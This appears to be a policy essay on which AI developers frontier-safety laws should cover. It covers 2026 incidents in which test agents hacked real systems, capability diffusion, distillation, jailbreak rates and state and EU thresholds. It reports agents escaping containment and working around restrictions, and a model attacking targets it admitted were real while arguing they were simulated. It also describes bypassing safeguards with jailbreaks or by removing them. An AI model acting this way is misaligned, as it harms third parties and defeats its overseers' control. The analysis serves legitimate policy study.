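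Ten of AISI's 122 runs is about 8 per cent, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 is one in 23,500. AISI had opened the connection deliberately, whereas Anthropic was searching a large archive of tests, most of them in environments that it had meant to seal, so the nearly 2,000-fold gap does not measure how careless each was. The comparison suggests that much depends on containment once a model of this kind has a hacking task to complete.

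Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently argued, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so using those models instead would not have removed it.

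### Incompetent compared with what?

The responsible organisation took days to months to discover the first attack in each incident. AISI's test began on 25 July, according to *The Courtesy Regime*, Harmonious Discourse's essay on how these incidents became public.

| Case | First attack | Responsible organisation found out | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
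| Anthropic's three intrusions | April | 24 July | Anthropic |
| RubyGems | 11 May | Unknown; outsiders published on 11 September | RubyGems |
| AISI's test | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | AISI |

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most capable AI developers, and AISI specialises in testing. A rule aimed at the organisations least skilled in AI would not have covered any of the four cases. Similarly, the SARS escapes happened at national research institutes.

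It makes more sense to compare an organisation's competence with the danger of what it handles. Write *c* for its competence at containing and monitoring a model, and *r*(*h*) for the competence that a model of hazard *h* requires. The organisation is too weak for its work when

*c* < *r*(*h*)

Suppose a leading developer scores 8 on safety competence and its newest model requires 9, while a start-up scores 3 and works with a model that requires only 2. The leading developer is the unsafe one, although it is much better at safety. If the start-up later obtains a model as dangerous as the leader's, it will fall six points short. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The rule-maker's next step is to estimate how many developers this will involve.

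This definition is useful only if a rule-maker can state the required competence before an accident. Otherwise it could be seen as circular, since anyone can conclude afterwards that the developer was not competent enough for the hazard. Stating the requirement beforehand looks feasible for part of the 2026 record. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, to watch the model while it works and to end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Engineers in other industries would recognise all three as ordinary precautions. Other parts of the record would have been harder to plan for. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and an inspector with a checklist could have approved the environment the day before. A developer needs several independent layers of protection against failures like that, so that one unknown flaw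 is not enough to defeat them all.

These organisations probably didn't lack skill either. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that an intruder had controlled one of its servers. Anthropic knew that it was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. Both employ people who could have explained the risk, so advice from a regulator would have added little. A rule that forced a delay might have helped more, for example by requiring someone with no stake in the test results to approve the restart.

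### The evidence on malicious outsiders

Outsiders have misused frontier models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. The group had told Claude that its members worked for a security firm doing defensive tests.

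These attackers wanted to do damage or profit from it, which makes their successes worse than accidents of similar size. According to Harmonious Discourse, the agents at Hugging Face attempted destructive operations only in a mode that simulates the result, and the only customer data they touched was five datasets related to their test. A criminal with the same access could have wiped the servers or sold what was on them. OpenAI expects attackers to develop groups of agents like the ones it lost control of, so its accident is evidence about future misuse as well as carelessness.

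Outsiders also attack the developers themselves. VentureBeat counted four incidents within 50 days that affected the software supply chains of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, meaning the outside code and release tools their products depend on. Attackers caused three, and a packaging mistake caused the fourth. None targeted a model. In one, a self-spreading program published 84 malicious package versions on 11 May, the same day OpenAI's agents began flooding RubyGems.

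Victims cannot easily tell a developer's accident from a malicious attack. In a notice that Scientific American quotes, Hugging Face at first described its intruder as the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. RubyGems made the same assumption. Anyone who counts incidents by the victim's first impression will probably attribute too many to malice. At Hugging Face, the correction came only because the responsible developer identified itself.

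Safeguards against malicious outsiders can deny help to the victim of a careless developer. Harmonious Discourse recounts that when Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because their safety training did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one. The engineers used an open-weight model instead.

The best direct evidence on misuse in biology comes from a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is some reassurance about amateurs, but the models date from mid-2025 and later ones are considerably stronger. A trial with novices also provides little evidence about how much a trained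 biologist would gain.

No developer set out to cause harm in any of the four accidents, and none of these cases of misuse depended on a dishonest developer. A rule-maker cannot infer from this record how common dishonest developers are, because it also leaves out those who cheated without being caught.

### Who appears in the record

An accident becomes public only if somebody detects it, traces it to a developer and publishes the result. Roughly:

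published accidents = accidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Detecting accidents takes skill and staff, so the least competent developers may report the fewest even if they hide nothing. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it had kept its records and could search 141,006 of them. Suppose one developer has 10 accidents, detects 8 and publishes all 8, while another has 40, detects 4 and publishes 1. A reader who saw only the published cases would think the first developer eight times as dangerous, although the second had four times as many accidents.

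Harmonious Discourse argues that the public learned of that summer's incidents only because particular people chose to speak, and that no law obliged OpenAI or Anthropic to publish. If so, other companies' silence is not evidence of either safety or concealment. In early August the essay listed Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the major Chinese developers as having disclosed nothing comparable. By the end of the month, Axios had reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

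A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to. The team first treated the alarms this set off as an ordinary security problem. The case suggests that such accidents are not limited to American companies, but it provides no evidence about developers with far fewer resources than Alibaba.

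Companies may also choose which failures to reveal. Harmonious Discourse suggests that they may prefer to disclose accidents that make their models look powerful, and the break-in at Hugging Face would fit that pattern. Anthropic's disclosure fits less well because it described weak passwords, an open connection and a misunderstanding with a supplier, which do little to make its models look powerful.

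Reports of misuse are also incomplete, because developers cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Published cases therefore come disproportionately from companies that keep their models on their own servers and monitor accounts for abuse. The ratio of reported accidents to reported misuse cases would mostly reflect how hard a few companies had searched for each. An anonymous survey of AI developers, like the one of Belgian laboratories, could give a first idea of how many accidents go unreported.

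## Estimating how many weaker developers will reach dangerous capability

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an ability from the first developers that have it to later and weaker ones. It can leave developers with models that need more care than they can provide. A rule-maker has to forecast how many developers will be in this position, and when, and then estimate how much risk each of them adds.

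### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The *performance effect* is that every developer gets more ability for the same money, so the biggest spenders move on to levels nobody had reached.

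Suppose a dollar of training buys three times as much each year as the year before, and a model becomes dangerous once its training would have cost $900 million at today's efficiency. Three developers keep their budgets fixed. The table shows what each developer's training would cost at today's efficiency, in millions of dollars, rounded.

| Training budget | Now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
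| $900 million | 900 | 8,100 | 72,900 |
| $100 million | 100 | 900 | 8,100 |
| $11 million | 11 | 100 | 900 |

One developer can build the dangerous model now, two will be able to in two years, and all three in four. Because of this access effect, a dangerous ability can eventually require less computing power than any fixed threshold in law. But by the time the second developer reaches 900, the first is at 8,100 and may have found dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors should test for new risks and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for the same abilities to become widely available later.

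Algorithmic efficiency could realistically triple each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year. Their range of five to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Their data end in 2023, so the rate may have changed since. Falling chip prices further reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

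The price of *running* a finished model seems to have fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Attackers and customers pay this price, so it is strong evidence of who can use a dangerous ability but weak evidence of who can train a model that has it.

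Even the price of running a model is hard to estimate. *The Price of Progress* cites other researchers' finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another. A forecast based on a single test could easily be wrong by years.

### How far behind the followers are

Measuring the gap in months avoids some of these difficulties. A follower's *lag* is the time between the release of its model and the release of the first leading model that performed as well. Most published measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, with the closed models of the leading American companies.

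In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The Chinese company Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI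 wrote itself.

Hacking ability matters more to a rule-maker than a general score. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's comparison for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model. These figures cover only released models. Leading companies also hold stronger unreleased ones, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so their real lead is longer.

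Measuring a weaker developer's lag in months can also obscure an ability that its model lacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Models get credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack, the last of which is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored 32 per cent overall, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives 76 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

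Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had first done this about five months before their report. In July, a forecaster might have concluded that weaker developers were still far from this most dangerous part of hacking. Fasano and colleagues used different tests and work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a test by the security company Irregular is consistent with their finding. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

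Z.ai is also much smaller than the American leaders. CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million, below the $500 million at which several American state laws treat a company as large. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all released open models within about eight months of the frontier, so a rule-maker should expect at least three followers. This count is a minimum because it leaves out companies that keep their models closed and anyone who starts from a downloaded model.

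### Distillation

In the table of training budgets, a developer that spends a ninth as much as the leader stays two years behind. Some real developers are much closer to the leader than one would expect from their revenue. Investors' money and published research partly explain this, and *distillation* may too.

To distill a model, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The teacher's developer has already done the long work of finding out what good answers look like, so the student only has to imitate them. The student's developer needs only an account that lets it send questions to the teacher, not access to the teacher's parameters.

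The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. The committees want tougher measures against these companies, and their report reads like an argument for those measures. Evidence about particular models is weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 "may be" a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim.

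Distillation can transfer a capability without the safety work that surrounds it. A leading developer trains its model to refuse some requests, filters inputs and outputs, and bans users who abuse it. A weaker developer that trains its own model on only the useful answers copies none of these safeguards. It can end up with a dangerous model without having faced the problems that led the leading developer to build them.

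The teacher model's safeguards may also limit what a student model can learn. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. Plausibly, a closed model that refuses to write attacks gives a student few examples to imitate. If so, refusals by the leading companies' models would delay followers as well as outsiders, at least until the followers train for hacking directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

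### Safeguards on the followers' models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the best public evidence about how weaker developers handle dangerous abilities. In July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into attacks, and the model refused none of them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around refusals. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested.

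Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American test. An earlier DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, according to Just Security. In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues then found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

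The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a different result for GLM-5.2. In an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, the model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks. The wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference from CAISI's result, which came from malicious questions. A model that refuses only when someone states a criminal purpose gives little protection, since a criminal can leave the purpose out.

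These results do not establish that Z.ai is incompetent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. CAISI also never managed to hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly known attacks that hide instructions in emails or documents, so Z.ai can build effective protections when it tries. Weak refusals may reflect a different view of what a model should help with, or a decision to put customers first, and a training course would not change either.

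Better refusals would achieve little once a model's parameters are public, so for an open-weight model the decision to publish matters more than the quality of the refusals. The House committees estimate that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI did not test any model with its safeguards removed, so it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse one.

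All these tests also concern misuse, and a model can be easy to misuse without being prone to accidents. There is much less evidence on accidents. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in a separate set of Irregular's tests. The agents at Hugging Face did their damage by working around restrictions. But nobody outside these companies has published a test of how well they contain and monitor their own models during development, which is what failed in the incidents of 2026.

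### What one more weak developer adds

These probabilities are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that each of five careful developers has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident is 4.9 per cent. Adding a sixth developer with a 10 per cent chance of an accident raises that chance to 14.4 per cent.

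If a regulator with limited staff halved the risk at each of the five careful developers, the total risk would fall from 14.4 to 12.2 per cent. Halving the sixth developer's risk instead would reduce the total to 9.7 per cent, more than twice the improvement, and would mean working with one company rather than five.

The conclusion reverses if an accident at one of the leading five developers is more than twice as bad as one at the sixth. For example, if a leader's accident does ten units of damage, because its models are more capable, and the sixth developer's does one, the expected harm is 5 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.5 units a year from the five leaders and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the sixth. Halving the leaders' risk would then prevent 0.25 units a year, compared with 0.05 from halving the sixth's.

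In general, if developer *i* has a yearly accident chance *p*ᵢ and its accident would do damage *d*ᵢ, then

chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

expected harm = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*d*ₙ

The regulator should focus where a given amount of effort reduces *p* × *d* the most, which may not be where *p* is highest or where the models are most capable.

The number of weak developers can reverse the answer again. The next table keeps the five leaders at ten units of damage per accident and adds more developers like the sixth.

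| Weak developers | Chance of at least one accident | Expected harm from leaders | Expected harm from weak developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.4% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 43.8% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 66.8% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 88.4% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Rule-makers should shift most of their attention from the leading developers to the weaker ones as the number of weaker developers with dangerous capability grows from one to ten. If they expect that growth within the life of a law, they should write the law for the later situation or plan to revise it.

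The first formula assumes that accidents are independent, meaning one developer's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely, which is doubtful. Developers share suppliers, as Anthropic's accidents with an outside company's test environments showed, and several may build on the same downloaded model. If the five leaders' accidents all came from one shared flaw with a 1 per cent chance of causing trouble, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 per cent instead of 4.9, but all five would happen together. An accident can also make later ones less likely, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The formula for expected harm does not require independence, but it does assume that damage adds up. Five accidents at once could easily overwhelm responders and do more than five times the damage of one.

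### Weakest links and optimistic releases

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied an extreme version of this problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, imagined a low, round island on which each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everyone. If *x*ᵢ is the height of citizen *i*'s wall, the island's protection is

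*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

This kind of protection is a *weakest-link public good*. Raising any wall except the lowest adds no protection, so it makes sense for the other citizens to help whoever has the lowest wall.

The weakest-link description does not quite fit the six developers. Halving the risk at the careful five still reduced the total from 14.4 to 12.2 per cent. In a pure weakest-link case, it would have achieved nothing. Most accidents so far have harmed particular victims, so preventing any one of them helps, whatever happens elsewhere. The description fits better when one failure makes everybody else's precautions useless. For example, if one company publishes a model that can guide an amateur through making a virus, refusals by other companies' models no longer protect much.

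Publishing a model is usually a decision, though, and a developer can make it carefully and still be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses such decisions, in which several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if they judge that the benefits exceed the harms. Their judgements contain errors, and the action goes ahead if even one of them is too optimistic, so a larger group is more likely to do something harmful.

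For example, suppose that releasing a model would do one unit of net harm. Each developer estimates the net value of releasing it, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also one unit, and releases it if the estimate is positive. Each developer has a 16 per cent chance of releasing the model by mistake, even though none is reckless. With five developers making independent estimates, the chance that at least one releases it is 58 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent.

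Greater competence lowers this chance. If better testing halves the standard deviation, the chance falls from 58 to 11 per cent for five developers and from 97 to 37 per cent for 20. Thirty-seven per cent is still high, which is why Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to each other, vote, or defer to the group when most of the others have held back. A rule would probably have to impose something similar on competing companies.

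The curse partly fits the spread of hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and a few months later Z.ai decided to publish GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities. The more optimistic judgement determined what everyone could download. But Z.ai may have had different aims rather than made an error, in which case better testing would not have changed its decision. The release may also have been beneficial, because defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. If it was, a rule that let the most cautious developer decide for everyone would have done harm.

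### What the leaders can do with their lead

One objection is that, because of the performance effect, weak developers always reach dangerous abilities after the leaders, who can use the interval to prepare. By the time an ability spreads, an accident or attack that uses it should do less damage, so *d* falls for every follower. On this view, the rule-maker should concentrate on the leaders and on using their lead well.

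Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders it trusted, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before a comparable open model existed. Fixing such weaknesses protects against careless developers as well as criminals, because an agent that escapes from a test can do less harm when the systems around it are secure. These fixes are also close to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, which depends on the best single effort rather than the weakest, because one team can fix a flaw for everyone who installs the update.

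Installing the update takes time, however, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack works until the user's copy updates, so users may be exposed for a few days even if the defenders have known about the flaw for months.

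Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence allies that governments can no longer keep strong hacking abilities in safe hands. That may be overstated, because in July the best open models still trailed badly on the hardest steps, and even a delay of a few months let defenders find thousands of flaws. But outsiders are already using the weaker models. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

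The lead also gives no protection once models with a given ability are cheap enough for anyone to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a model with the abilities Mythos Preview had in April 2026 could run on a home computer by about April 2027, and export controls on advanced chips would do little to stop people from using it.

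How useful a lead is depends mostly on how quickly defenders can respond. Software companies can repair an urgent flaw within days. The first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed faster than any before them, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Weaker developers will have models that help people make viruses well before a defence like a vaccine is ready if those models spread as quickly as hacking models have.

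## Deciding which developers the rules cover

Companies much smaller than the American leaders already have models with dangerous abilities, and legislators have to decide which companies to cover. A rule for everyone who trains a model would burden thousands of harmless projects, but one limited to the richest companies would leave out the developers most likely to lack safety staff.

### The line that three American states drew

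California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match, through New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three laws use the same two thresholds. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

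Every frontier developer must publish a short notice with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. Every frontier developer must also report the most serious incidents to the state and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Most other duties apply only to large developers. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires them to hire an outside auditor every year.

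The laws also share a definition of *catastrophic risk*. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
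- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

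Misuse and accidents both fit this definition, whether the developer was careless or dishonest. But the harm must come from a single incident, which narrows the definition considerably. If agents from one model broke into 1,000 companies in unrelated incidents and did $2 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

### How the revenue line rose

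California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later puts most of its duties on even fewer companies.

Legislators first set SB 53's revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. By September they had raised it to $500 million. The committee's September 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53*, lists the increase among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Another change removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation.

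The legislature acknowledged that the exemption might not last, formally finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed".

The increase affects companies such as Z.ai, which had $105 million in revenue in 2025. If Z.ai had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have counted as large in 2026 under the earlier threshold but not under the final one.

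### The European line

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The regulator can also designate a model trained with less, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Ten thousand registered business users count as a sign of wide reach. A panel of scientists can alert the regulator to models below the EU threshold that pose systemic risk.

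The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its preamble says that small companies should have simpler ways to comply, but a start-up that trains a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations has the same basic duties as Google. Like any other developer, it may try to persuade the regulator that its model does not pose a systemic risk.

European law is narrower than the American laws in one respect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act applies to models that a company has put on the EU market, and that lawyers are unsure how far it covers models that a company only uses internally. That uncertainty could matter for a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The American laws apply from the start of training, so a developer cannot avoid them by not releasing a model.

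### Four developers under SB 53

These companies are invented.

| Developer | Training computation | Yearly revenue | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 5 × 10^26 | $40 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Frontier developer |
| Foreign laboratory, open weights | 5 × 10^25 | $600 million | Not covered |
| Retailer that fine-tunes the start-up's model | 10^24 of its own | $2 billion | Disputed |

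The giant has every duty, and a breach can cost it up to $1 million.

The start-up must publish the short notice and report grave incidents, but it need not write a safety framework or publish any risk assessment. The section on fines covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use it against the start-up even for a deliberate lie about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois limit their main fines in the same way. Even if the start-up's revenue jumped from $80 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, it would not count as a large developer until January 2028, because the law uses the previous year's revenue.

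The foreign laboratory has no duties because its model is below 10^26, and its revenue of $600 million doesn't change that. In Europe, the same model would be at five times the threshold. If the laboratory's next model passed 10^26, being abroad might not exempt it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California. New York's law applies to any frontier model operating even partly in the state, which is likely for a model that anyone can download. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets could still be difficult.

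The retailer's duties depend on which training counts toward its model's total. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task). On that basis the retailer's model took 2.01 × 10^26 operations, and the retailer is a large frontier developer with every duty the giant has. Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the statute seems to require this. The technology-policy analyst Neil Chilson (2025) argues in *More on SB 53* that firms which only adapt someone else's model have no duties.

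The wording of the definition gives Chilson some support, because it describes a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and the retailer itself used only 10^24 operations. The Illinois definition omits those words, so the answer could differ there.

Curl points out that if the rules count the computation from a model's original training as well as from fine-tuning, Airbnb might become a frontier developer just by fine-tuning a customer-service model. Airbnb may not be able to find out whether it is covered, since Alibaba did not disclose how much computation went into Qwen, the model Airbnb uses. But if the original training does not count, a company could offer a model close to the frontier with very little oversight. Curl would count all the computation but cover only companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

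### How quickly a fixed number ages

Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, a halving about every eight months (range five to 14), gives a rough timetable. If *h* is the halving time, an ability that needs *C*₀ operations today will need only *C*₁ after

*h* × log₂(*C*₀ / *C*₁) months

An ability that needs just over 10^26 operations today falls below the American threshold almost at once. The time it takes to reach smaller developers is more informative than the time it takes to cross that threshold.

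| Fall in computation needed | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| From 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 (the foreign laboratory's budget) | 8 months | 5 to 14 months |
| From 5 × 10^26 (the giant's model) to 10^26 | 19 months | 12 to 33 months |
| From 10^26 to 10^25 (the European line) | 27 months | 17 to 47 months |

In about eight months, the foreign laboratory could use its existing computers to train a model that would take 10^26 operations today, and SB 53 would still not cover the laboratory. LawAI also expects models trained with less than 10^26 operations to outperform today's best models soon, though it doesn't give a rate of improvement.

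Distillation could make the number obsolete even sooner, because a student model needs much less computation than its teacher. Curl warns that a developer could train a large teacher privately and release only the student. SB 53 does not say whether the teacher's computation counts. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, an earlier text of that state's Act, defined distillation, but the amended Act drops the definition.

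A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford to train models with 10^26 operations, and some of those models will be far behind the frontier by then. The threshold would burden the companies that train them while missing more dangerous models that took less computation.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) accepts that numerical thresholds need regular updating, but defends them as a way to keep a rule narrow. The states plan to review their thresholds on different schedules. The California Department of Technology collected public comments on the definitions in the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* until June 1, 2026, and must send its recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. New York's new AI office will make its first report, with any suggested changes, in January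 2028, and the Illinois agency will do so in January 2029. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall to an eighth of its level between the Californian report and the Illinois one. The Californian and Illinois officials can only recommend changes, which legislators would then have to pass as amendments.

### The dispute over revenue

Chilson objects to the $500 million line, arguing that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The trade associations California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include some of the largest technology companies, also told California's legislature that the bill should address a model's risk, not its developer's size. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) repeats the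 argument and adds that both states overlook companies that modify other people's models.

These critics could cite the expert working group that Governor Newsom asked for advice after his veto, which cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company. Such thresholds may miss small developers with powerful models and catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Chilson counts about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks and hospital systems, but expects nearly all of them to license a model instead of training one.

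The working group and the trade associations both used DeepSeek as their example of a small company with an influential model. It is a poor example of the revenue line's effect, because California would not cover a model like DeepSeek's V3 even if it abolished the revenue test. By the company's own figures, V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the American compute threshold and a third of the European one.

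The critics' motives also matter a little. A legislator could make the law consistent by covering small developers too or by covering no developers at all. Chilson, who thinks the costs exceed the benefits for companies of every size, would prefer to cover none. Developers under $500 million still have the basic duties, though the trade associations' letter gives the impression that they are completely exempt.

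Defenders of the exemption first point to the cost of compliance. Writing a framework and assessing risks every quarter takes much the same staff time at a small company as at a large one. If it cost $2 million a year, that would be 2.5 per cent of the start-up's revenue and 0.005 per cent of the giant's. Chilson acknowledges that without the exemption, the law might protect established companies from new competitors. Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and has to comply with it in full, told legislators that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's clear and narrow scope, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

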